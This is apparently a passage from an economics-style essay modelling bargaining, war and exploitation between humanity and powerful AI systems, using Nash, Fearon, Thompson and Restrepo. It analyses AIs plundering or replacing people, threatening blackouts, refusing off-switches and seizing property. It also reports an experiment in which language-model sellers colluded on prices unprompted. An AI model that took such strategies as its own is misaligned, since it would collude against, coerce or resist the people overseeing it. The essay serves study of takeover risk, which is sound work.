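People who refuse a bad offer assume that the other side will have to accept the refusal, but a side that can use force may not have to. In the land case, the ability to seize the site raised the enterprise's fallback from 30 to 80 and cut the landowners' from 20 to zero. The landowners' payoff fell from 30 to 4, although nobody seized anything. Coercion changes payoffs by moving the disagreement point from which both sides measure their gains.

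### Choosing what to threaten

Nash's 1950 solution took the disagreement point as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he let the two sides choose it. Each side first announces what it will do if there is no deal, and it can't back out later. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the sides then divide the gains as in the 1950 solution. Each side picks its threat for its effect on the final deal, and if the theory is right, neither has to carry out its threat.

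If the sides are dividing money, the rearranged payoff formula shows what makes a good threat:

human payoff = (1 − a) × S + a × d_H − (1 − a) × d_A

Suppose people could respond to a failed deal by cutting the power to the AI's data centres, which would lower the AI's fallback payoff by 20 and people's by 5. With equal bargaining weights, the AI's loss raises people's payoff from a deal by 10 and their own loss lowers it by 2.5, so the threat leaves them 7.5 better off. If the AI side has a weight of 0.9, the AI's loss raises people's payoff by only 2 and their own loss lowers it by 4.5, so the threat leaves them 2.5 worse off.

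The formula doesn't depend on who causes the damage. At a weight of 0.9, the AI would therefore gain 2.5 by threatening the same blackout itself, even though it would lose four times as much as people would if the blackout happened.

A threat helps people only if it would hurt the AI more than *a* / (1 − *a*) times as much as it hurts them. When the weights come from Rubinstein's model, *a* / (1 − *a*) equals people's discount rate divided by the AI's. If the AI is ten times as patient as people are, they need a threat that would do more than ten times as much damage to the AI as to themselves. The table compares the blackout with an investment in self-sufficiency, such as local food and power, that raises the human fallback by 10.

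| Change to the disagreement point | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout that costs the AI 20 and people 5 | +7.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Self-sufficiency worth 10 to people | +5 | +8 | +9 |

Retaliation loses value as the AI becomes more patient, while self-sufficiency gains it.

Nash's assumption that threats are binding matters a great deal here, because people might not go through with the blackout if the talks failed. It would leave them 5 worse off and win them nothing. Thompson drops the assumption in a model of sanctions. An AI that cares only about making paperclips wants zinc that people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. After a theft, people can accept the loss, or they can pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for instance with a fine or a limit on its computing power. The AI prefers unpunished theft to buying, and buying to punished theft.

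Whether the AI buys the zinc or steals it depends on how people would respond to a theft. Suppose a theft would leave them 10 worse off if they did nothing. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would leave them only 6 worse off, they will do it, and an AI that foresees this will buy the zinc. If responding would leave them 12 worse off, they will do nothing, and the AI will steal. The sanction is believable in the first case because people get their zinc back, whereas the blackout gets them nothing back.

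Thompson accepts that some thefts will be too small to be worth punishing, much as societies tolerate some crime. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. People would then have a reason to punish an early theft at a loss to discourage later ones, but only while they were still strong enough to do so.

### The range of peaceful settlements

When sanctions no longer work, the disagreement point may be war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war as a lottery in which the winner takes everything in dispute and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. If side A wins with probability p, and sides A and B lose c_A and c_B by fighting, as fractions of the value in dispute, both prefer peace whenever A gets a share between p − c_A and p + c_B.

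Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing 100. The AI has a 95% chance of winning a war, which would cost it 8. It expects 95 − 8 = 87 from fighting, so it would concede up to 13 to avoid war. The war would cost humanity 3, so humanity expects 5 − 3 = 2 from fighting. Any settlement that gives humanity between 2 and 13 is better for both sides than war.

The settlement's position in this range depends on how the two sides bargain. An AI that can make a single final offer needs to give people only slightly more than 2. If both war payoffs count in full as fallbacks and the AI has a bargaining weight of 0.9, people get 2 plus a tenth of the surplus of 11, or 3.1.

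People do much better if war is an outside option, which the AI can take only by refusing an offer and ending the talks. Suppose people can live on an income worth 20 while the talks continue. Without the possibility of war, the AI would get 72. Its war payoff of 87 is higher, so by the outside option principle it gets exactly 87, and people keep the full 13. In the land case, treating seizure as an outside option would leave the landowners with 20 instead of 4. But this protection disappears if the AI can present its own offer as final, as Shaked's telephone traders could.

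The limit of 13 also shrinks as the AI gets stronger. It is the sum of the AI's expected loss of 5, from a 5% chance of losing 100, and its war cost of 8. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 99% and its war cost fell to 2, it would concede at most 3. The costs in Fearon's model are relative to what a side could win, so for an AI with enormous ambitions for the disputed resources, the cost of a war that would devastate a human country might be very small.

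In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human levels of power because, he writes, strategic models of conflict don't apply when one side is far more powerful, as when people step on ant-hills.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Fearon gives two explanations for war, misjudgement and the inability to commit to a deal, both of which the land case illustrated. He traces misjudgement to private information that each side has reasons to misrepresent.

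Misjudgement can lead to war. Suppose people believe that the AI's chance of winning is only 70%. They then expect 30 − 3 = 27 from fighting, while the AI still expects 87, so the two sides together demand 114 out of 100. If people had put the AI's chance at 85%, they would have expected 12, and the demands would have totalled 99, just within the 100 available. A settlement is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of the AI's chance differ by less than their combined war costs, which are 11 in this example.

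Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a wider gap between an AI and people. They have no previous wars to learn from, and a war might be fought through computer networks with untested methods. Scores on developers' tests of AI capabilities don't translate into a chance of winning. People may also be overconfident, particularly if they think of AIs as tools that could never become opponents. Each side could also bluff, which works better when neither knows much about the other's strength.

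An AI and people who agree about their present strength could still fight because the balance between them will change. Suppose they share 100 a year for ten years, and each has an even chance of winning a war in the first year. War would cost each side 50, and the winner would take everything for the ten years, so people would expect 500 − 50 = 450 from fighting at once. If they keep the peace for a year, the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%. It would then expect 855 − 50 = 805 from fighting over the remaining 900, so it would concede at most 95 over the last nine years. Even if the AI gave people the whole 100 in the first year, they could count on at most 195 in total, which is less than the 450 they would expect from fighting at once.

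People would therefore attack first, even though an even split would give each side 500 without a war. The AI could promise them 50 a year, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Powell (2006) identifies large, rapid shifts in power as a common cause of such failures.

The patience of the weakening side makes this worse. People who cared only about the first two years wouldn't attack, because they would expect 50 from fighting and up to about 111 from peace if the AI spread its later concessions evenly. The political scientist Tingley similarly finds that when a side may lose bargaining strength, it has more reason to fight the more it values the future.

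Goldstein thinks AIs are likely to produce large shifts in power. More data and computing resources make them more capable, sometimes suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. He cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents can often avoid war during a gradual shift by bargaining, which would make sudden jumps in capability the most dangerous. If this is right, slower AI development could lower the risk of war even if the AI eventually became just as strong.

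Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that agreed to let people install an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and an AI that won the right to improve itself would be stronger. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift power to a limited extent.

Fearon doubts that an indivisible issue is often the real obstacle to a deal, since the sides can add cash or decide the matter by lot, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. So even if an off-switch can't be divided, people could offer the AI a payment for accepting one. But the payment is useful to the AI only if people can't later use the switch to take the payment back, which is again a problem of commitment.

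If a war started, the two sides might have trouble limiting it. Human armies often stop at what Schelling called *focal points*, obvious boundaries such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, which each side expects the other to respect. These usually work because each side has something similar to lose. An AI might have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres might be in human cities.

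Goldstein's remedies include better tests of AI capabilities and limits on how fast those capabilities grow. He also suggests publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster, or giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Territory would improve the AI's fallback, but if the AI has a weight of 0.9, territory worth 10 to it would reduce what people get by only 1. That could be a small loss to accept for making a war less likely or less destructive. It would be a bad bargain if the AI could use the territory to build up its forces.

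### An AI that lives off human output

Thompson also considers a case where people have no means of resistance, because the AI is too strong for sanctions to work and there is no rival AI to flee to. Even then, the AI may not take everything, because people left with nothing will produce less in future.

In each period, the AI can plunder people or tax them. The model uses three quantities:

- S_a is what the AI gets in the period when it first plunders people.
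- T_a is what it gets in each period if it taxes them and leaves them enough to keep producing.
- s_a is what it gets in each later period after plundering them, when they produce little.

Let δ be the AI's discount factor for one period. Taxing is worth T_a in every period, or T_a / (1 − δ) in total. Plundering is worth S_a now and s_a from the next period on, or S_a + δ × s_a / (1 − δ). Comparing the two totals shows that the AI prefers to tax when

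δ ≥ (S_a − T_a) / (S_a − s_a)

The top of the fraction is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of plundering, and the bottom is how much its takings would fall after it plundered. Suppose people produce 10 per period, of which the AI can tax 4, but would produce only 1 per period after being plundered. The threshold is then (10 − 4) / (10 − 1), or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 values taxing at 8 and plundering at 11, so it plunders. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 40 and plundering at 19, so it taxes.

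If each period lasts a year, the threshold corresponds to a discount rate of 50%. An AI with a lower rate would tax people instead of plundering them. Patience therefore protects people when the AI can use force, whereas it reduced their share in voluntary bargaining. For example, when an AI that faced a replacement hazard of 100% a year and didn't care about its successor had to bargain, people got 95% of the surplus. If it could use force, it would take everything while it had the chance, because its discount factor is only about 0.37.

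The threshold doesn't measure how much the AI leaves people. If they would keep producing 10 when left with only 2, the AI would tax them 8. Thompson points out that an AI might limit its own taxes, for example by fixing them in advance, so that people would invest more and produce more for it to tax. He applies the same logic to slavery, where a patient AI would provide food, health care and education if they raised output. This incentive protects people only as productive assets, so it wouldn't protect those too old or ill to produce anything.

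In Thompson's last model, an AI has only one chance to take what people own, so it has no reason to preserve their future output. If people produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. They can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it then has to pay people in advance to produce it.

The AI also has to wait for the goods, so it agrees only if it is patient enough. Say the goods are worth 8 to it on delivery, and it could get 6 by ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere. It will pay in advance if its discount factor over the wait is at least 6/8, or 0.75. Thompson assumes that people then deliver, because the AI would otherwise take whatever they had.

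The model leaves out the possibility that an AI pays, collects the goods and then takes its payment back. People could reduce that risk by asking for something they can use up at once, such as medical treatment, but they couldn't safely accept machines or land. Withholding output would also be hard on people, since they would have to live at subsistence level until the AI agreed to pay.

### When the AI can do without people

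In both the taxation and credit models, the AI has no way to replace human output. Thompson justifies this assumption with comparative advantage. Even if an AI could make zinc better than people can, it might gain more by leaving zinc to them and spending its processing time on harder problems. But the AI might also be able to build machines to make zinc on the same land, without using much of its processing time.

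Suppose the AI in the taxation example can also replace people with machines, at a one-off cost of 50. The machines earn it 6 a period, compared with the 4 it gets by taxing. Replacement is then worth 6 / (1 − δ) − 50, which is more than the 4 / (1 − δ) from taxing when δ is above 0.96.

| AI's discount factor | Value of plundering | Value of taxing | Value of replacing people | What the AI does |
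|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 8 | −38 | Plunders |
| 0.9 | 19 | 40 | 10 | Taxes |
| 0.99 | 109 | 400 | 550 | Replaces people |

Patience therefore protects people only up to a point. At discount factors between 0.67 and 0.96, a more patient AI has more reason to preserve what people produce. Above 0.96, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 4% a year, it has more reason to end the arrangement. An AI with the 0.5% discount rate from earlier examples would be well past this threshold. The threshold would fall as machines got cheaper. If replacement cost 25, an AI with a discount factor above 0.92 would choose it.

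A very patient AI might still have better uses for its money. If it could invest the 50 elsewhere at 5% a year, it would earn 2.5 a year, more than the extra 2 from replacing people. It would then put off replacement until it had used up its better investments, however little it discounted the future. In a fast-growing economy, that could give people a lot of time.

Better alternatives for the AI also undermine the credit model. If the AI could get 7.5 by ignoring people, it would pay in advance only if its discount factor were at least 0.94. If it could get more than 8, it would not trade, however patient it was.

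What happens to people after replacement depends on whether the AI needs their land and energy. Thompson argues that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, though it might still harm people, such as by polluting. He suggests people could pay it to stop. If the pollution costs them 30 and the AI could prevent it for 10, any payment between 10 and 30 would make both sides better off. But people would need something the AI valued at 10 or more, and a self-sufficient AI might want very little that they could offer. If it did want their land, it would have less reason to accept payment for leaving them on it.

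### The price of a permanent concession

The replacement example shows a more general problem with relying on patience. A more patient actor will pay more now to end a permanent concession. Paying people 2 a year forever costs an AI 40 in present value if it discounts at 5%, and 400 if it discounts at 0.5%. The more patient AI would therefore accept a war or a rebuilding programme that cost up to ten times as much to end the payments.

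*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that the chance of a permanent advantage can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. A settlement avoids the losses from fighting today but gives up that chance, and the rewards of the advantage can compound over time. *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) applies a similar argument to rivals who can't enforce long-term contracts about arms and who fight for a better future position despite the losses.

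We can adapt Fearon's range to yearly payments to see how much difference patience makes. Suppose 100 a year is in dispute forever, the AI has a 95% chance of winning it all, and war would cost the AI C once. With a discount rate of r, the most it would concede each year is

(1 − 0.95) × 100 + r × C

If C is 160, the AI would concede up to 5 + 8 = 13 a year at a 5% discount rate, but only 5 + 0.8 = 5.8 at 0.5%. The second term comes from the one-off cost of war, and it shrinks because a more patient AI can spread that cost over a longer future. The first term comes from the risk of defeat, and it stays the same because a more patient AI also has more future to lose. People facing a patient AI would therefore gain more from defences that might defeat it than from the ability to do damage it could repair.

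Patience also affects whether the two sides can reach and keep a deal. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models two states that must first agree on one of two treaties and then keep it. Each state prefers a different treaty, and both lose by going without one. They hold out until one gives in.

If both states care a lot about the future, each gains more from winning the better treaty and loses less from a delay, so both hold out longer. In one of Fearon's examples, the better treaty improves a state's position by a fifth more than the worse one does. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the standoff lasts one year on average in the least efficient equilibrium. With a rate of 1%, the same formula gives an average of ten years.

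Fearon warns that this delay may disappear if the states can propose compromises between the two treaties, as the players in Rubinstein's game can. With private information, long delays are possible but not certain.

Once the states have a treaty, patience helps them keep it. A state that cheats gains until the other side notices, then loses the benefits of cooperation for good. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the discount rate multiplied by the time it takes to detect. Suppose an AI gets 0.5 a year from a deal with people and could get 2 a year by cheating, but would lose 1 a year once people noticed and cooperation ended. In Fearon's model, it would keep the deal as long as the discount rate times the detection time was below about 0.69. An AI that discounted at 5% would keep the deal if people could detect cheating within about 14 years. At 0.5%, it would keep the deal if they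 could detect cheating within about 140 years. An AI that expected an unrelated successor within a year or so would cheat unless people could catch it within about eight months.

This could make patient AIs good partners for long agreements that people can't monitor closely. Some historical evidence suggests that enforcement is often the smaller problem. Fearon cites studies of trade, arms and financial talks in which governments worried less about cheating than about who would back down. But he adds that governments rarely negotiate seriously over agreements they don't think they can enforce, so these cases may make enforcement look easier than it is.

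The detection times also depend on the AI having something to lose when cooperation ends. If it could replace people and earn 0.5 a year without them, it would lose nothing when the deal ended, so it would gain by cheating however patient it was and however quickly people noticed.

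## When several AI systems are at the table

Every example so far has had a single AI side. Several AIs with different goals might bid against one another for what people own, or they might trade among themselves and leave people out. Which is more likely depends on what each possible group could achieve by itself.

### Two AIs and one site

Game theorists call any group of players who might act together a *coalition*. Its *worth* is the total its members can make without anyone else. A division is in the *core* if no coalition could make all its members better off by leaving.

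Suppose two AIs want to use the same site, and only one can. Either AI and the site's human owners can make 60 together. Alone, each AI makes 20 and the owners make 5. The three parties can therefore make 80 in total, with 60 from the site and 20 from the other AI working alone.

The core contains only one division. The first AI and the people could leave and make 60, so the second AI can't get more than 20 of the 80. The same reasoning limits the first AI to 20, and people get the remaining 40.

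Bidding leads to the same result. If the first AI offers people 30 and keeps 30, the second can offer 31 and keep 29, which is more than the 20 it makes alone. The bids stop at 40, where an AI gets 20 whether it wins or loses. The AIs' patience makes no difference, because an AI that holds out for a lower price loses the site to its rival.

If the two AIs bargain as one bloc, their joint fallback is 40 and the surplus is 80 − 40 − 5 = 35. With a bargaining weight of 0.9 for the bloc, people get 5 + 3.5 = 8.5, which is 31.5 less than when the AIs compete. If the bloc were as patient as people are, people would get 22.5, or 17.5 less than under competition.

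A weaker rival helps the people less. Suppose the second AI could make only 40 with the people, and so would pay at most 20 for the site. The core now allows the people anything from 20 to 40, and patience matters again. Abreu and Manea find in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* that a version of the outside option principle holds when a seller bargains with several buyers one at a time and everyone is very patient.

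In the example, a deal with the first AI creates a surplus of 35 and a deal with the second creates 15. If people and the first AI were equally patient, people would gain 17.5 from bargaining with it, so the option of selling to the second AI would not increase their gain. If the first AI's bargaining weight were 0.9, people would gain only 3.5 without that option and 15 with it. Even a weak rival can therefore help people a lot when the strongest AI is very patient.

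People can also compete with one another. If two owners each have an equally good site and each AI needs one, the core allows any price from 5 to 40. If a third owner has a site too, one of the three will go without a buyer and make only 5. That owner would accept anything above 5, so none of the three can charge more than 5. Economists have criticised the core for being this sensitive to one extra seller. If the three owners could bargain together and keep two of the sites off the market, they would get 40 for the third site and make 5 on each of the others, for a total of 50 instead of 15.

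### AIs that can supply each other

Suppose two AIs can make 90 together without people, all three parties can make 100 together, and people can make 5 alone. The AIs won't accept less than 90 between them, so people can't get more than 10. If the AIs bargain as a bloc with a bargaining weight of 0.9, people get 5.5.

In both examples, people can get at most the total minus what the AIs would make without them, if the outcome is in the core. That limit was 80 − 40 = 40 when the AIs needed the site, and it is 100 − 90 = 10 here. Competition can raise people's payoff to this limit but not above it.

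A large number of AIs does not by itself protect people. If the AIs can buy their chips, energy and repairs from one another, each new AI may even make people easier to leave out. People's bargaining position depends on whether they hold something that the AIs can't supply to one another. A site they hold, for example, helps them only while the AIs have no good substitute for it.

This limits what people can gain from giving AIs contract and property rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes such rights and argues that today's law leaves people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does. But the proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. In the second example, a deal with people adds only 5 to what the two sides make separately, so the AIs have little reason to avoid a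 conflict.

### Whether the AIs would collude

The AIs give people 31.5 more when they bid against each other for the site than when they bargain as a bloc. They could avoid this by agreeing not to compete. Suppose a similar site comes up for sale every year. If the AIs pay people 8.5 and share the rest, each gets 35.75 a year, compared with 20 if they compete. An AI that cheats by offering people slightly more than 8.5 keeps about 51.5 that year, but its rival then starts bidding, and the cheater gets 20 in every later year.

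Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a condition for such an arrangement to last. Each side's discount factor must be at least

(cheating − colluding) / (cheating − competing)

where each term is what the side earns in one period. Here that is (51.5 − 35.75) / (51.5 − 20) = 0.5, so any AI with a discount rate below 100% a year would keep to the agreement. With more AIs, each gets a smaller share from colluding and has more to gain by cheating. For n AIs, the threshold is 1 − 1/n. Ten AIs could collude if they all had discount rates below about 11%, and at a rate of 0.5% about two hundred could. Patience doesn't affect the price when the AIs compete, but it makes them more likely to stop competing.

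Secrecy would help people only a little. Keppo and colleagues also consider sellers who notice cheating only some of the time. By their formula, the two AIs in this example can keep colluding as long as the chance of noticing cheating is at least their yearly discount rate. For AIs that discount at 0.5%, a chance of one in 200 is enough.

The theory shows that collusion could last, but not that AIs would start it. Keppo and colleagues tested whether they would, using copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model as sellers of competing products. Each copy set a price every period without knowing how demand worked. The prompts gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient sellers a discount factor of zero. Each setting had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

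| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price of $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% |

The two patient sellers came close to the monopoly price of $1.92 without being told to cooperate. An impatient rival roughly halved the increase, although in the paper's model it should have ended collusion. AI buyers could presumably hold down the prices they pay people in the same way.

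The percentages compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers, so they understate the markup for five sellers. In the paper's demand formula, the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. For five sellers it would be about $1.31, and their average price was about 15% above that. For three sellers, the same formula gives a monopoly price of $2.00, exactly what they charged.

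Differences between the AIs protect buyers only in some cases. When the DeepSeek model competed with a simpler learning program, the two never settled on a stable high price. But when it competed with a version less than half its size, prices still rose by 21%, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Keppo and colleagues also report that GPT-5 mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Such instructions could help with AIs that work as delegates, but AIs with their own goals might ignore them.

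AIs might also stop being rivals. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggests that they could merge or build a single successor that pursues a combination of their goals. In the site example, that would leave people with 8.5 permanently.

### Moving to a rival

In the site example, the AIs have to buy what they want. Thompson also asks whether competition could protect people from AIs that can take it. In his exit model, several equally strong AIs each control a territory. Each can take anything from the people in its own territory but nothing from the other AIs. People can't punish an AI, but they can move some of their production to a rival's territory.

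In each period, the local AI can steal everything or *skim*, taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, those who can leave do so permanently. This choice is like the one between taxing and plundering in Thompson's model of a single dominant AI, and the same formula gives the lowest discount factor at which the AI holds back. The only difference is that the AI now loses future income because people leave.

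Suppose people produce 10 per period and the AI can skim 4. If they could all leave, the threshold would be (10 − 4) / (10 − 0), or 0.6. If only 80% of production could leave and the rest stayed, the AI could still take 2 in each later period, and the threshold would rise to 6/8, or 0.75. If only 60% could leave, the AI could take 4 in each later period by robbing those who stayed, as much as it could by skimming from everyone. The threshold would then be 1, which no AI that discounts the future at all could reach.

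People can't move land or power plants, so exit mainly protects skills and portable property. Ease of switching matters in ordinary markets too. In the *ordered bargaining* model, a buyer approaches suppliers one after another and can expect a lower price if she can switch between them easily.

Even a modest switching cost can remove the benefit of having a rival AI if offers aren't binding. Suppose the people in the site example had to spend 10 on adapting the site each time they switched AIs. The rival could promise them 40 and then lower its offer once they had spent the money, because going back would cost them another 10. If they foresaw this, they would have no reason to switch, and each AI could bargain as if it had no rival. With a weight of 0.9 for the AI, people would again get 8.5.

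Exit also requires a rival that takes less than everything. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less of what people produce, or be more benevolent. He doesn't explain why competition itself would make a rival take less. One possible reason is that an AI that robbed newcomers would attract no more of them, but this would restrain only an AI that cared enough about later arrivals. The amount the rival would take also limits how much the local AI can take. If the rival would take 3 per period and people would lose the equivalent of 1 per period by moving, the local AI could take up to 4 before they left.

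Thompson accepts that exit fails if the AIs collude or if one of them is far stronger than the rest. The AIs could, for instance, agree to turn away anyone who tried to move. Patience gives an AI a reason to skim instead of stealing, but it also makes such an agreement easier to keep.

### Whether seizure would set a precedent

People who can't offer the AIs anything they need would have to rely on some other protection. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs would respect human property to keep their own property safe. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could change the constitution to let them seize it, and they would win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because owners everywhere would fear being next, and many would stop working and investing. He thinks AIs that own property would reason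 the same way about people, even if human labour were worthless.

His main historical evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized industry and took crops from the peasants. In the AXRP interview, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But the country was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from the people who did the work. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, points out that property rights are useful because they encourage people to produce things. If AIs did all the work, they could seize human property without discouraging any producer.

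Assadi replies, as Barnett does, that today's useful AIs will be obsolete one day. The most advanced AIs might never become obsolete, but they may need weaker AIs to work for them. After a seizure, the weaker AIs might demand higher wages, go on strike, or even destroy their own data centres if they thought they were next.

This argument also depends on patience. Suppose an AI expects that in twenty years it will be obsolete and own property worth 1,000. It could gain 20 now by joining a seizure of human property, but this would add five percentage points to the chance that newer AIs later take everything it owns. The expected loss is 50 in twenty years, which is worth about 45 today at an annual discount rate of 0.5% and about 19 at 5%. The AI would therefore refuse to join if it were patient enough to discount at 0.5%, but would join at 5%.

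The five-point increase in risk is the weak part of the calculation. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AIs could rob people without making other AIs feel less safe, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking a hen's eggs. If other AIs saw the seizure that way, it might add only half a point to the risk, and even the patient AI would join.

AIs may also have better ways to judge one another than watching how they treat people. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or build a third AI that both sides trust. People couldn't take part in these arrangements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

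Assadi doubts that AIs will be so good at coordinating. Neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them, and one side could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. He also argues that large differences in sophistication don't usually lead to robbery when both sides live under the same laws. For example, Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't take his stock.

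American slavery is an example on the other side. For generations, the law protected white citizens' property while treating enslaved people as property, and the clear line between the groups let owners feel safe. Filan raises the case of animals, which people kill for food without fearing that this will set a precedent for how AIs treat humans. Assadi answers that animals have never followed a rule against killing, and that most people have never considered how AIs might judge humans. But Filan's impression is that even most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian.

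Some AIs might also side with people against other AIs. Suppose two AIs and humanity are bargaining over 100 units, and any two of them could overpower the third and split the total. If the AIs agree to take 50 each, people can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The excluded AI can then offer people 50. Every division can be undone by a better offer, which game theorists call an empty core, so every party has some reason to want a rule that protects whoever is left out. But this reasoning applies to people only if their joining an alliance would change who wins.

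Assadi thinks that denying AIs rights would make a division between AIs and humans more likely, and that much depends on how AIs enter the economy. He expects that a powerful society of AIs would be more likely to seize human property if it suddenly confronted people from outside. He considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the clearest historical case of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out. If many kinds of AI instead developed gradually inside organisations that also included people, AI and human property would be mixed, and a rule that cancelled only human claims would be harder to apply.

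## How humanity's fallback could shrink

Human property claims affect the bargain because people who refused a deal would live partly on what they owned. They would also have the food, energy and goods they could produce without AI cooperation, and wages from any work that others still needed. Suppose their own production is worth 12, their property 10 and their wages 8, so their fallback, d_H, is 30. If the AI side has a bargaining weight of 0.9, each unit people lose from any of these sources reduces their payoff from a deal by 0.9.

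Humanity's fallback includes only the wages people earn from other people or from AIs outside the negotiation. Wages from the AI side stop if the talks fail, so they are part of the surplus.

### Why comparative advantage sets no minimum wage

A common reason for expecting human work to keep its value is *comparative advantage*, David Ricardo's explanation of why two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 pages of software or grow 10 kilos of grain, while a person can write one page or grow one kilo. To grow a kilo, the AI gives up 10 pages of software, while the person gives up only one. If the person grows grain and trades it for five pages a kilo, both do better than they would alone. Both can gain from trade however productive the AI becomes, as long as they give up different amounts of software to grow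 a kilo.

The theory of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade, and doesn't cover whether a person can live on what she earns. If an hour of her work is worth one kilo of grain and she needs two kilos for every hour she works, she will starve even if she specialises exactly according to the theory. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

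Her position gets worse if the land has a more profitable use. Suppose she grows $2,000 worth of grain a year on a rented hectare, and an AI could earn $10,000 a year by covering it with solar panels. The rent will rise towards $10,000, and she will have to stop farming even if she is willing to work for nothing. She is still relatively better at growing grain than at writing software, but she no longer has anywhere to grow it. If farmers gave up enough land, the price of grain would rise, which would help farmers who owned their fields and hurt everyone who had to buy food. A farmer who owned the hectare could collect the higher rent herself, but her income would then come from her property rather than her work.

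In the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to make a narrower argument, that people could keep well-paid jobs if AI faces limits that don't apply to people, such as a shortage of computing power or legal caps on the land and energy that data centres can use. If an hour on a powerful computer earns $500 in drug design, nobody will use it to replace a bookkeeper who costs $30 an hour. But if data centres can bid freely for the land and energy that people need, the limit applies to people too.

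### Wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages once computers can do every kind of valuable work. He assumes that reproducing any human task takes a finite amount of computing power, or *compute*, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. A worker's wage then settles at or below the value of the compute that could replace her. If the compute needed to do an hour of a nurse's work could earn $40 elsewhere, no hospital will pay her more than $40 for long.

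Restrepo explains why AIs wouldn't leave any essential work entirely to people, even though Ricardo's theory might seem to predict that they would. If only people did some of this work, their fixed output would hold back growth as AIs produced more of everything else, so compute would move into the human work too. He calls this *bottleneck* work, and his examples include growing food, producing energy and keeping order. People might keep some *supplementary* work to themselves, such as hospitality or crafts, because the economy can grow without more of it. But they would keep it only if competition among them had pushed their wages below the cost of replacing them.

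As compute grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers about 10^21. If replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, replacing all eight billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times today's compute. With compute doubling every year, the world would reach that level in 16 to 23 years, and labour's share would then be at most half.

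Total wages do not fall in this model, even though their share does. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a small group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If that raised total output, the move would already have happened in an efficient economy, so these workers must earn at least as much in the AI economy as they would in the zone. The proof works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that people's combined income from work and land would rise in any case because they own the land.

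That answer depends on humans continuing to own land, which is in doubt if AIs can buy or take it. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, also expects land and energy to be the main constraints in the long run, and considers it highly plausible that wages will eventually be too low to live on. Because he expects AIs to respect human property, he sees people's security as coming more from their capital than from their jobs.

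Wages could fall long before automation is complete. In *AGI Scenarios*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh hold the supplies of capital and labour fixed and find that wages stay high while labour is scarce, but drop sharply once automation passes a threshold above which an extra machine is as useful as an extra worker. This happens even though some tasks still need people. Restrepo finds that the path of wages depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, total wages rise smoothly while workers move between tasks. If software is the limit, an occupation's wages can drop suddenly when an AI learns the last task that only those workers could do.

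Physical work might delay the fall. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that reproducing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work. In its example, labour's share stays near one half for decades and reaches zero by year 100. But the example starts with 10^22 operations a year and about 500,000 workers, whereas Restrepo's figure for the world's computers is equivalent to about 3 × 10^28 operations a year. With that figure and 3.5 billion workers, the same formula gives a delay of about 62 years at the example's growth rate of 22% a year, or 18 years if compute doubles annually. The delay therefore depends mostly on how fast compute grows and on whether physical work really takes that much computation to reproduce.

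### What the evidence on wages can show

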